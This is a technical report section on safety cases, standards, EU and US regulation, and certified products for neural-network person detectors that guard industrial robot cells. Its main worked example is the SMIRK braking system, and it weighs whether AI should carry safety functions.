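*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, a YOLOv5 network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian there. A second network, an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs that part of the image. If the reconstruction is poor, the system treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake.

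The operating conditions are limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The safety case still needed all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes, from data requirements to a log of known errors. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the final tests, using simulated people who were not in the training images.

The results show why a safety case has to trace an error through the whole system. Within 50 m, the pedestrian detector alone missed 0.18% of the people, far below the permitted 7%, but it also produced too many false detections. Adding the autoencoder reduced false detections to the permitted level but raised the miss rate to 3.2%. About 2,550 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of a construction worker. The people in the training images wore casual or business clothes, and the autoencoder rejected the man in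 work clothes as unfamiliar.

Borg and colleagues accepted this because the driver can still brake, and braking unnecessarily at speed can kill. A robot cell has no driver, so anything unfamiliar should stop the robot instead. The construction worker would then have been safe, despite causing needless stops. But Borg and colleagues switched off their autoencoder for objects less than 10 m away because it was unreliable at close range, and everything in a robot cell is usually within 10 m of the sensor.

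SMIRK's evaluation also included 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course. SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios where the person had started only 15 to 20 m away. Good detection cannot prevent a collision if the distance is too short. Braking at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios is also compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%.

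SMIRK is a useful model for structuring and documenting a case. Its numbers do not transfer to a robot cell, since a limit of 7% missed pedestrians per image is far from one missed person in 30 million approaches. Borg and colleagues add that the non-human objects in simulated scenes vary very little, so simulator tests give little information about false alarms in a real hall.

### The top of a case for a robot cell

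If a cell lets the network override a scanner when the network detects a vehicle, the top claim could be that the safety function fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour under the stated operating conditions. Five other claims would support the top claim.

| Claim | Why it should hold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The protective field is large enough | The distance formula uses worst-case times | Measured response and stopping times |
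| The scanner stops the robot unless there is an override | No single fault disables the chain | Certificates, PFH calculation, fault tests |
| The network labels a person as a vehicle in fewer than one approach in 30 million | Tests cover all operating conditions | Recorded and staged approaches, with error rates for each condition |
| An override covers only the vehicle and lapses without a current signal | The safety controller enforces both limits | Design review, tests with frozen and delayed images |
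| The operating conditions still apply | Monitoring detects changes | Light readings, camera checks, incident log |

Writing the case down shows its weak point before anyone builds the cell. An engineer can support four of these claims with ordinary methods, but not the claim about mislabelling. A year of recordings from one cell on two shifts, with 120,000 approaches and no errors, would support an error rate of one in 40,000, which is 750 times the required rate.

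The integrator then has to limit the override further, pool data from many similar cells, or give up the override. Giving it up removes the claim about mislabelling from the assurance case, along with the need to test for it.

### Keeping the case valid after installation

A safety case describes the cell as it was when the engineers wrote it, but the cell can change afterward. For example, a camera can move. If a camera 4 m above the floor tilts by one degree, the computed position of a point directly below it shifts by 7 cm, and that of a point 4 m to the side by 14 cm. The 0.40 m allowance in the example cell covers the detector's own error, with no margin for this shift. Wang and colleagues warn that even a small calibration error could lead to a collision.

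The robot can help check the camera. At the start of each shift, it could move its gripper to a few known positions, and the software could compare them with the positions the camera reports. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) develops a related idea, predicting what the sensors should report under each possible fault and using the robot's movements to tell the faults apart.

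New clothing and layouts need a procedure, because the software may not detect the change. The construction worker in SMIRK's tests shows that clothing can affect detection. Before a factory introduces new protective suits, somebody should wear one in the stopped cell and approach from every side. A new cabinet or pallet rack may hide part of the floor, so the integrator has to check the cameras' view again and record a new image of the empty cell.

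Hawkins and colleagues require the running system to monitor the assumptions behind the case. In their example, a self-driving car that relies on daylight measures the light level and returns control to a human driver when it falls too low. If an assumption fails in a robot cell, the robot can slow down or stop. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest checking statistically whether the incoming images still resemble the training data.

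A second channel is the best source of information about drift, because every disagreement between the two points to an error in one of them. But either channel can hide the other's failure. If each misses one person in 5,500 and people approach 30 times an hour, an unnoticed failure of one channel raises the rate of dangerous misses to about one every 180 hours, even though the robot still stops for nearly everyone. The software should therefore record whether each channel detected the person on every approach, so that a failed channel shows up within minutes.

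Smaller changes take much longer to find. If the network's miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, monitoring will very probably catch a miss within 100 hours. A rise from one in 30 million to one in three million could go unnoticed for 34 years of continuous operation. Monitoring can therefore catch a moved camera or a new uniform that the network does not recognise, but it cannot confirm that a cell still meets PL d.

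An incident log should contain these disagreements, along with near misses, unexplained stops and every threshold change. AMLAS calls for an "erroneous behaviour log" even before installation, listing the errors engineers expect and the planned response to each. SMIRK's log includes partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's problems at close range. If an error occurs in the cell that is not in the erroneous behaviour log, the analysis behind the safety case was incomplete.

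Engineers can use logged errors to retrain the network, but it should not keep learning while it is protecting people. ISO/IEC warns that continuous learning undermines earlier verification, because the network's behaviour changes from what they tested. Training on more images of the same kind can also bias a network towards common situations at the expense of rare ones. If 99% of a cell's recordings show people walking upright, a network retrained on them may become worse at detecting people who crouch.

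A retrained network is a new component, and installing it may have legal consequences. Before it replaces the old network, the integrator can run it in shadow mode beside the old one and check that it detects everyone the old one detected, and the people in the incident log. Part of every new batch of images has to stay out of the training set to serve as test evidence.

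## Which standards and laws apply to a neural network in a safety function?

After completing a safety case, an integrator must still satisfy an assessor, who works from standards, and the authorities, who enforce laws. Standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. In the European Union, if a manufacturer applies a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has recognised for a particular law, the authorities presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

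Among the standards that apply to a robot cell, ISO 12100 covers risk assessment for any machine, and ISO 10218 covers robots and their cells. ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508 cover control systems, and IEC 61496 and IEC 62998 cover sensors. Kurzidem and colleagues found that the machinery standards apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software but give developers little guidance on choosing a model, reducing its errors or measuring its safety.

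| Standard | What it governs | What it means for a learned person detector |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Risk assessment | Determines whether the cell needs a detector at all; no method for learned software |
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 (2025) | Robots and cells | Set the distance and the performance level, whatever sensor does the detecting |
| ISO 13849-1, IEC 62061 | Control systems of machines | Grade the whole chain; their software rules assume a written specification |
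| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | The 2010 edition advises against AI above the lowest level; the new edition admits some AI under extra requirements |
| IEC 61496 | Light curtains, scanners and similar devices | Tests with standard test pieces, which reveal little about a network |
| IEC 62998-1 and -3 | Any sensor that protects people | Require evidence of detection under stated conditions; Part 3 covers algorithms built from training data |

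### Risk assessment, robots and control systems

Under ISO 12100, a designer identifies a machine's hazards, estimates the risks and reduces them first by changing the design, then by adding guards and protective devices, and last by warning users. A person detector is a protective device, so the designer should first ask whether a slower robot or a lighter workpiece would remove the need for it. The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) explains how to include machine learning in this assessment, but it excludes safety-related sensors and control systems that use AI.

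Kurzidem and colleagues began their Fraunhofer project with such an assessment, which produced one requirement for the whole system: "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel." They split this into smaller goals and assigned some of them to the network. They call that assignment non-trivial and consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for a model at the start. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because a limit on missed approaches follows directly from the performance level and how often people approach the robot. Converting that limit into a score on single images is the hard part.

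ISO 10218 has one part for the robot as a product and another for the finished cell. The 2025 edition, which now contains the separation distance formula, has no special rules for neural networks. The formula and the required performance level are the same for a network as for a scanner.

Engineers can grade the safety function under either ISO 13849-1 or IEC 62061. Both standards combine calculations for hardware failures with rules for developing software. The software rules rely on engineers writing requirements, deriving a design from them, and checking each step against the previous one. Engineers can't trace a neural network's millions of learned parameters back to written requirements in this way.

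Recent revisions of these standards do little to close the gap. Changes in the consolidated edition of IEC 62061 include example uses of software and rules on how independent the people who check software must be (IEC, 2026). The ongoing revision of ISO 13849-2, which covers validation, adds guidance on well-tried components and fault exclusion (ISO, 2026). Fault exclusion lets engineers leave a fault out of the analysis if they can justify that it will not occur. This guidance hardly helps with a neural network, because it has no long record in safety functions and nobody can rule out that it will overlook a person.

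### What IEC 61508 advises about AI

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many other standards build on it. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. In terms of dangerous failures per hour, PL b and PL c correspond to SIL 1, PL d to SIL 2 and PL e to SIL 3.

Part 3 of IEC 61508:2010, which covers software, rates development techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the rating for AI is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at every higher level. The standard therefore advises against AI in a separation monitoring function at PL d, which corresponds to SIL 2. The Fraunhofer project aimed for PL b, which corresponds to SIL 1.

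A developer may use a technique that is not recommended, but has to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. The entry also concerns AI for correcting faults, an idea that predates neural networks able to find people in images. An assessor can still cite it as a reason for caution, but it contains no criteria for judging a person detector.

### Classes of technology and levels of use

The technical report TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024) provides the most useful framework for classifying AI in safety functions. It classifies AI by both how well existing methods can assure the technology and how closely the technology is involved in the safety function. The report contains information and examples but no binding requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

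Technology belongs to class I if developers can build and review it under existing safety standards. It belongs to class II if those standards are not enough but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently, and to class III if no known set of methods can. One product can contain technology from several classes. The program libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can be class I, while ISO and IEC consider the deep-learning model more likely to be class II or III.

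A person detector may fall in class II or class III, depending on the application. A network for one well-lit cell, with recorded approaches, monitored lighting and a second sensor, could reasonably be placed in class II. If the same network were offered for any factory, without stated operating conditions, any class other than III would be hard to justify. The developer has to support the choice of class with evidence, much as in a safety case.

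The level of use runs from A1, where the AI can make decisions within the safety function, to D, where the AI has no influence on the safety function. By these definitions, the designs discussed so far would be classified as follows.

| Use of the network | Level |
|---|---|
| It alone decides whether the robot stops | A1 |
| It lets the controller ignore a scanner when it reports a vehicle | A1 |
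| It is one of two channels that can stop the robot | A1 |
| It only checks whether another detector's images look familiar | A2 |
| It proposes zone sizes during development, and an engineer decides | B2 |
| It slows the robot early, and a scanner does all the protecting | C |
| It counts finished parts on a separate computer | D |

Level B1 covers AI that can make decisions automatically during development. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, as early slowing does. But the level depends on the whole design. If an integrator relies on early slowing to justify shrinking the scanner's field, the network moves from level C to A1.

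ISO/IEC allow a network to learn during operation only at level D. At levels A1 to C it may learn only during development, so even a network that merely slows the robot early has to stay fixed while the cell is running.

For class II technology at levels A1 to C, developers need an "appropriate set of requirements", which they assemble from existing safety concepts and the methods in the ISO/IEC report. These include testing, a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits, and redundant or diverse designs. For class III, no suitable set was known when the report was published. At level D, the usual safety standards are enough for every class, because engineers only need to show that the AI cannot affect the safety function.

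### The new edition of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

The third edition of IEC 61508 adopts these classes. According to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the draft scope of Part 1 covers class I algorithms, and class II algorithms only in combination with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440. It has no such provision for class III.

The draft scope also notes that integrity levels can apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. A supplier could therefore sell a computer module rated SIL 2 to run a network that has no rating, so buyers should ask which part the rating covers.

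IEC has nearly finished Part 1. The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) lists the clarification on AI among the main changes. The committee vote on Part 3, which covers software, ran from February to May 2025 (IEC, 2025), and IEC registered the final text on 1 June 2026. The draft scope of Part 3 refers to the same classes and the same two ISO/IEC documents.

For class II, much depends on TS 22440. ISO/IEC started it as a single document, then cancelled that project on 6 May 2024 and registered Part 1 as a new project the same day. Part 1 is to contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to DIN, the German standards body, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. Developers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards, so it will not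 replace ISO 13849-1.

The committee vote on Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, but a committee draft still has to pass another round of drafting and voting before publication. A class II detector can qualify under IEC 61508 only through requirements that are not yet final, so until they are, a developer and an assessor have to agree on a substitute. They can use TR 5469 as a starting point, but another assessor may not accept the result.

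### Standards for sensors

The IEC 61496 series covers established devices, including light curtains and laser scanners, and grades them as type 2, 3 or 4. The draft of IEC 62998-1 (IEC, 2026) describes the guidance in IEC 61496 as clear but limited to particular technologies, typical indoor conditions and objects that represent parts of an adult's body. The general control standards accept any technology but give too little guidance on detection.

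IEC 62998-1 is meant to fill this gap. It centres on systematic capability, the degree of confidence that design errors will not defeat the safety function. This focus suits a neural network, whose dangerous errors are mostly systematic failures. The standard also covers detectors that must distinguish people from other objects, such as workers from vehicles.

IEC published the document as a technical specification in 2019 and is now turning it into a full international standard. The vote on the draft closed on 1 May 2026, and publication is planned for September 2027. Besides the annex on simulation, the new text adds requirements on security weaknesses and limits the performance class that can be claimed for a combination of two sensors.

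Of the published machinery documents covered here, only IEC TS 62998-3 (IEC, 2023) has a process for learned algorithms. It gives one development flow for algorithms written from requirements and another for algorithms built from training data. Its guidance covers design, integration and maintenance, and sets no upper limit on the performance class.

Under the specification, the manufacturer must determine from the intended use which objects the sensor has to handle and their relevant properties, such as how strongly clothing reflects light. Where this is not reasonably practical, the integrator or end user must identify them on site, following a procedure the manufacturer supplies. A supplier of a person detector should therefore deliver the camera with a method for checking new protective suits, not just a list of supported clothing.

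Some of the effects it names apply directly to camera systems. Developers using several fixed sensors have to consider objects hidden anywhere in the zone, whether an object looks similar from different sides, and interference between identical sensors. Developers using depth cameras that compare two views have to consider low contrast and repeating patterns, such as a grey overall against a grey floor or a worker in front of a slatted wall. These effects can spoil the distance reading even if the network recognises the person.

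The IEC also expects integrators to obtain algorithms, or tools that generate them, from cloud services. An integrator who downloads a detector gets no evidence that covers their cell, and has to produce or buy that evidence.

### Why developers borrow from road vehicles

Car makers had already separated two ways in which a system can be unsafe before ISO wrote ISO/PAS 8800, the specification that the Fraunhofer team borrowed. ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough to be safe, such as a camera that confuses a white lorry with the sky. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on estimating a battery's charge, explains that ISO/PAS 8800 works alongside both standards and adds safety requirements for the AI part.

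The main sensor standards for machines cover some of the same topics as ISO 21448, but not how to improve an imperfect network until it is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 describes this process as a cycle in which developers derive requirements, collect data, train and test, look for the causes of errors, and then start again with better requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the requirements come from sources including the safety requirements assigned to the AI, a definition of its possible inputs, and weaknesses that appear in operation.

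The cycle also includes the rest of the system. If tests show that a network cannot meet its share of the safety requirement, the developers have to change the safety concept. In a robot cell, they could add a scanner or restrict the network to slowing the robot.

The process in ISO/PAS 8800 transfers well to robot cells, but the automotive targets do not, because a robot cell has no driver who could still prevent an accident. Kurzidem and colleagues therefore kept the machinery performance levels and took only the method from ISO/PAS 8800. Following it also gives a machine builder no presumption of conformity under EU machinery law. ISO/PAS 8800 may change soon, since ISO received proposals in February 2026 for new parts on concepts and general requirements (ISO, 2026).

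### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It applies to machines and, separately, to safety components, and its definition of a safety component now includes software. A company that sells person-detection software for robot cells can therefore be selling a regulated product even if it supplies no hardware.

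The definition of a manufacturer also includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use, so a factory that builds its own cell has the same duties as a supplier. Machines designed for temporary use in research laboratories are exempt, including many of the experimental systems described earlier. The exemption ends when somebody moves the system to a production line.

Before using or selling the machine, the manufacturer has to carry out a conformity assessment, which shows that the machine meets the essential safety requirements in the Regulation, and then attach the CE marking. For most machines, the manufacturer may do this alone. For the categories in Annex I, Part A, a notified body has to take part, meaning a testing organisation that an EU country has designated for the task. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six such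 categories, among them vehicle lifts. Two concern machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
- machines with embedded systems of this kind that nobody has placed on the market separately, in which case the notified body assesses only those systems

The Regulation requires a category on this list to present a serious risk and meet at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment. Both of these further conditions currently apply to learned person detection. The Commission can move a category to the less strict Part B, so mature standards could eventually make third-party assessment necessary less often.

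### Does a frozen network evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Nearly all person detectors learn during development and then stay fixed, so the rule could cover almost all of them or almost none, depending on whether learning during development counts.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a frozen network counts because its behaviour emerged from learning, which makes it hard to predict even after learning stops. Intertek's example is a safety monitor with a fixed network that responds to patterns it has never seen. Intertek sells assessments of AI and machinery, so it stands to gain from a broad reading, although that does not make the argument wrong.

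The wording and drafting history support the narrow reading. A frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so "self-evolving" describes it poorly. If lawmakers had meant to cover every learned component, they could have written only "using machine learning approaches". The Commission's 2021 proposal listed safety software "including AI systems", and the final text replaced this with the more specific phrase.

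But under the narrow reading, two of only six mandatory categories would cover almost no products, because hardly any developer would let a safety function go on learning in operation, and ISO/IEC's framework does not allow it. The reasons for listing a category, missing standards and uncertain risk assessment, also apply to a frozen network. On balance, the purpose of the rule favours the broad reading, although its wording favours the narrow one. Guidance from the Commission would carry weight with authorities, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Regulation.

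The dispute matters less for detectors sold as separate products than for networks that integrators themselves build into cells. Part B of Annex I includes protective devices designed to detect people, with or without machine learning. Their manufacturers may do without a notified body only if they apply harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Current standards seem unlikely to do that for a learned detector.

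| Situation | If frozen networks count as self-evolving | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a learned person detector as a safety component | A notified body has to assess it | A notified body has to assess it unless harmonised standards or common specifications cover all relevant requirements |
| An integrator builds a network into the safety function of its own cell | A notified body has to assess the embedded system | The integrator can generally assess the cell alone |

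An integrator in the second situation would be sensible to involve a notified body anyway. The assessment costs money and takes time, but a cell with an invalid CE marking may have to stop operating, and after an accident the integrator would have to defend an untested legal reading as well as an unassessed network.

### Retraining a network in service

Retraining can raise the question of conformity again. Under the Regulation, whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the duties of a manufacturer. A modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

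Suppose a factory retrains its detector and the new network misses kneeling workers more often. The risk has increased, and the manufacturer did not plan the change. If the factory then has to add a scanner and rewire the safety controller to compensate, this is a substantial modification. If it goes back to the old network instead, it probably has not made a substantial modification. Updates that the manufacturer planned and described in advance are not substantial modifications either, so a manufacturer who expects to retrain should define from the start which changes are allowed and which tests each new version must pass.

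Under this definition, a factory could install a worse network in an unplanned update and avoid a "substantial" modification by adding no protection, but it would still be breaking its duty as an employer to protect its workers.

The essential requirements in Annex III also require the machine to log the versions of safety software uploaded after it enters service, and to keep this log for five years after each upload. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. A factory that already logs each disagreement between its network and its scanner would have much of this material.

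### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as risk management, training data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in the Act's Annex I and that law requires third-party assessment of the product.

The dispute over whether a frozen network is self-evolving also affects how the AI Act classifies an integrator's embedded detector. If the network is self-evolving, the detector needs a notified body and meets the Act's test for a high-risk system. Otherwise, the cell needs no third-party assessment and the detector does not meet that test.

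The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Under the original Act, the requirements apply directly to products whose laws are listed in Section A of Annex I, where the 2024 text placed machinery. For products whose laws are listed in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the requirements take effect mainly through the product law itself. A manufacturer planning a cell for 2028 should check how the amended annex treats machinery, because that determines whether the technical file has to follow the AI Act or the machinery law.

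A learned detector that enters the EU market in February 2027 has to satisfy the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements, even though the AI Act's high-risk duties will not yet apply.

### The United States

The United States has no counterpart to the notified body for robot cells. The main document is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national version of ISO 10218:2025 published by the Association for Advancing Automation (A3). Its requirements for separation monitoring are therefore essentially the same as the international ones, and it also has no method for learned detectors. The standard is voluntary, but customers often require it when they buy.

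UL 1740 covers robots and robotic equipment as products, including the risks of fire, electric shock and injury. A testing laboratory can certify a robot or a system against it. A certification mark on the robot does not cover the camera and neural network in the finished cell.

OSHA has no specific standard for robots and does not approve cells before they are used. It enforces general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during servicing, and it requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. Its inspectors can use a voluntary standard such as R15.06 as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it.

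Responsibility in the US thus lies mainly with the employer, whose decision to use a learned detector may be examined only after an accident. A factory could legally start using one without any outside assessment. If the detector then missed a worker, the employer would have to show why relying on it was reasonable, and would struggle, as a European manufacturer would, to find a standard that specifies how many misses are acceptable and how to measure them.

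## Which person-detection systems have been certified for robot cells?

Nearly all certified systems for robot cells measure distance or movement and react to any object, as a laser scanner does. Searches of the web and trade press for AI person detection with a SIL, a performance level (PL) or a certificate from a TÜV testing body found only one learned detector whose maker claims such a certificate. The Czech company Invanta says its NeuraSafe camera is certified to SIL 1, which corresponds to PL b or c. These searches could have missed a product certified under another description.

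| System | What it uses to detect people | Safety level |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyEYE (Pilz) | Cameras that monitor 3D zones | PL d, Category 3 |
| FreeMove (Veo Robotics, 2021) | Infrared depth sensors | PL d, Category 3 |
| safeVisionary2 (SICK, 2023) | Depth camera | PL c |
| LBK (Inxpect) | Radar that detects movement | PL d, Category 2 |
| MR-1 (Mantis Robotics) | Distance sensing built into the robot | PL d |
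| SR-1 (Sensory Robotics, 2026) | Depth sensors | PL d, Category 3 |
| ADAR (Sonair, 2026) | Ultrasound | PL d, Category 2 |
| NeuraSafe (Invanta, 2025) | Camera and neural network | SIL 1 |

The categories describe how a system responds to faults. In Category 3, no single fault disables the safety function. In Category 2, automatic tests check the function at intervals, so a fault can disable it until the next test.

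### What a certificate covers

exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for ADAR, a 3D ultrasonic sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, is dated 29 June 2026 and rests on IEC 61508, ISO 13849 and IEC 61496-1. The certified function is to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects "larger than the device's detection capability" in a protective zone and bring the machine to a safe state. As with a light curtain, size decides what the sensor has to detect, so the function does not depend on recognising a person.

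The certificate gives a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one dangerous failure in 760 years, based entirely on faults in the electronics. A dangerous fault occurs about once in 38 years on average, and the PFH counts only the 5% of these faults that the sensor's self-tests miss. Separate tests under IEC 61496-1 address how well the sensor detects a human body.

The certificate covers one hardware version and software version 2.0.0. If a learned detector had a similar certificate, retraining its network would create a new version that the certificate would not cover.

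Using a certified sensor also does not make the cell certified. exida requires a PFH calculation for the whole safety function. If a function depends on four of these sensors, their combined PFH is 6 × 10⁻⁷, or 60% of the limit for PL d, before counting the controller and the drives.

### Certified sensors that do not recognise people

Camera systems reached PL d long before the current interest in neural networks. Industrie Online's *SafetyEYE security camera system* describes a Pilz product that monitored up to about 72 m² for objects entering warning and protective zones that the user drew in three dimensions. The system could detect an arm when mounted no more than 4 m above the floor, and it needed at least 300 lux of light.

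FreeMove introduced separation distances that change as the robot and the person move. Sobalvarro, Vu and Denenberg of Veo Robotics reported in 2021, in *Announcing Safety-Certified Veo FreeMove®*, that TÜV Rheinland had certified the system. According to the company, its sensors emit infrared light and measure how long the light takes to return. Robotics 24/7's *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove* quotes the chief executive on four years of work on "vision algorithms" and a rule-based element. This suggests conventional software but does not rule out a learned component.

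SR-1, from the Cincinnati company Sensory Robotics, also measures the travel time of light. The company's announcement, carried in Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), lists UL 1740 certification, PL d and a PFH of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷. According to Electronics For You, the approval process examined how the system responds to equipment failures and disruptions of its safety function. The announcement does not mention a neural network. Robotics and Automation News (2026) describes "a smart control system that understands its surroundings", which could describe software with or without one, so a buyer who needs to know has to ask.

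The word "AI" in an announcement is just as uninformative. Werner, in *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot*, reports that Mantis Robotics markets its MR-1 arm as "Physical AI". But the arm detects objects by measuring their distance, and the certificate, from the testing company SGS Fimko, covers the robot under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm needs to react quickly because it can move at up to 10 m/s. At that speed, the gap to a walking person closes by 12 cm in a hundredth of a second. With the detector in the example cell, which takes 0.37 s to respond, the gap would close by 4.3 m before braking began.

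Radar is also fast. Allied Automation, a distributor, gives a response time below 0.1 s for Inxpect's LBK system. That response time alone would shorten the separation distance in the example cell by 0.70 m. A manual for another Inxpect radar, hosted by manualedistruzioni.it, warns that stationary objects in view, especially metal ones, can limit detection, and robot cells contain a lot of metal.

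SICK's safeVisionary2 depth camera reaches only PL c. A strong arm usually needs PL d or e, so the camera would not be enough by itself. Robotics and Automation News (2023) gave the camera's safety range as 2 m at launch and listed mobile robots and light collaborative arms among its uses. SICK now gives a protective field of up to 4 m.

Two other camera products reach higher levels. *SafetySight Iridio safety camera* (all about automation) describes a device for levels up to PL d that checks the area for moving people before a machine restarts. *Machine vision system Sentinel®*, a trade-fair listing from Automation Expo, lists SIL 3, which corresponds to PL e, for a pair of cameras that detect people or objects near automatic machines. Camera-based systems can therefore reach high levels, but a learned detector must also be proven to recognise people, which is the obstacle.

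### NeuraSafe, a learned detector at SIL 1

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that the company's camera sensor has been certified for functional safety under EN 61508, the European version of IEC 61508, and calls it the first of its kind to be certified. The sensor stops a machine, prevents it from starting or warns the operator when it detects a person in a critical zone. Technický týdeník, a Czech trade weekly, names TÜV as the certifier but doesn't specify which TÜV company. It describes a robot that slows when somebody enters an orange zone and stops when they enter a red one, while the AI distinguishes people from material and trolleys. Brno Region confirms that Invanta's sensors contain a camera and a computing unit with a neural network.

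By this description, the network decides whether the robot stops, which would put it inside the safety function. But Invanta's notice gives no miss rate, no operating conditions and no response time beyond "within milliseconds", so it is unclear whether the assessor judged how reliably the network recognises people or mainly the hardware, the conventional software and the development process. This matters because, at 30 approaches an hour, the network would have to miss fewer than one approach in three million to stay within the upper limit for SIL 1.

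The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI at levels above SIL 1. Invanta writes that it is already working on further levels.

Technický týdeník presents NeuraSafe as a replacement for fences on lines where robot arms handle heavy loads. SIL 1 is usually too low for such arms, so NeuraSafe's certificate does not justify removing the fence. NeuraSafe could guard a machine that can only bruise somebody, or slow a heavy robot early while a scanner provides the stop.

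### AI cameras for vehicles, and platforms for developers

Learned detectors already have certificates on mobile machines, but for a different job from separation monitoring. LUIS, a German camera maker, reports that BG BAU, the accident insurer for the construction industry, certified its EDGE AI camera in March 2025 under the test principles GS-Bau-70 and GS-Bau-71. LUIS's *The world's first safe AI camera* describes a further model that recognises people and warns the driver, who may still see anyone the camera misses. The company gives no SIL or performance level for this model and says it aims for intervention in acceleration and braking.

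The chip maker NVIDIA offers the most extensive programme for developers, Halos for Robotics, announced on 22 June 2026. It includes computing hardware, an operating system and example applications (NVIDIA, 2026). The main example for learned detection is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. In NVIDIA's design, ceiling or wall cameras and a neural network monitor the loading area. The system mutes the forklift's own protection while the forklift is inside the trailer and the network detects no workers outside. It restores that protection when a worker enters, or when a monitor detects a blocked camera or unfamiliar images.

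The network in this design can turn off protection, so it must meet the safety function's full reliability requirement. If workers entered the loading area four times an hour while the protection was off, the network would have to miss fewer than one entry in four million to meet PL d. The component that combines the camera views forwards an event only if it passes a high confidence threshold. Developers can and should change this rule for the event "a worker has entered", because it errs in the dangerous direction when the system does not respond to a worker with a low score.

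The monitor for unfamiliar images helps when the lights fail, but it may not help when the network misses a worker in an ordinary scene. In the experiment by Thumm and colleagues, monitors of this kind caught hardly any of the wrong predictions.

A conventional sensor could also do much of this. When the forklift is inside the trailer and no other vehicle needs to be in the loading area, a light curtain across the entrance would detect anyone who walks in, without having to recognise them. The network is easier to justify at a dock where several vehicles come and go.

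None of this amounts to a certified person detector. NVIDIA calls the forklift example a "safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland". In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the computer module, operating system and sensor link for "functional safety certification readiness". NVIDIA also runs an inspection laboratory, accredited by the US body ANAB, which checks whether partners have built NVIDIA's components into their products correctly. The partner then takes the laboratory's certificate to an independent agency, which decides on the final certification. Part of the module is "capable" of SIL 3, but this rating covers the hardware that runs the decision logic, not the neural network that detects people. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* refers readers to third-party documents for the exact scope of any certification.

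The first company to build on this platform is Agility, whose two-legged robot Digit works in warehouses and factories. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that every Digit deployed so far works behind physical barriers. The fifth generation is meant to run human detection on board and share space with people at a safe distance.

Other systems are at earlier stages. RealSense (2026), which makes depth cameras, offers person detection for "enhanced safety" as a beta feature, and Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype for robot cells.

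### Should AI ever carry the safety function?

Some safety practitioners reject the idea outright. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman argues that AI can improve navigation and routing but that safety must stay separate from it, because AI can behave unpredictably in unusual situations. MarketScale identifies Bearman as the chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, a warehouse automation company, so his objection does not come from hostility to automation.

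In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, similarly advises keeping a certified, deterministic safety channel independent of the AI, so that an error in the AI cannot disable it.

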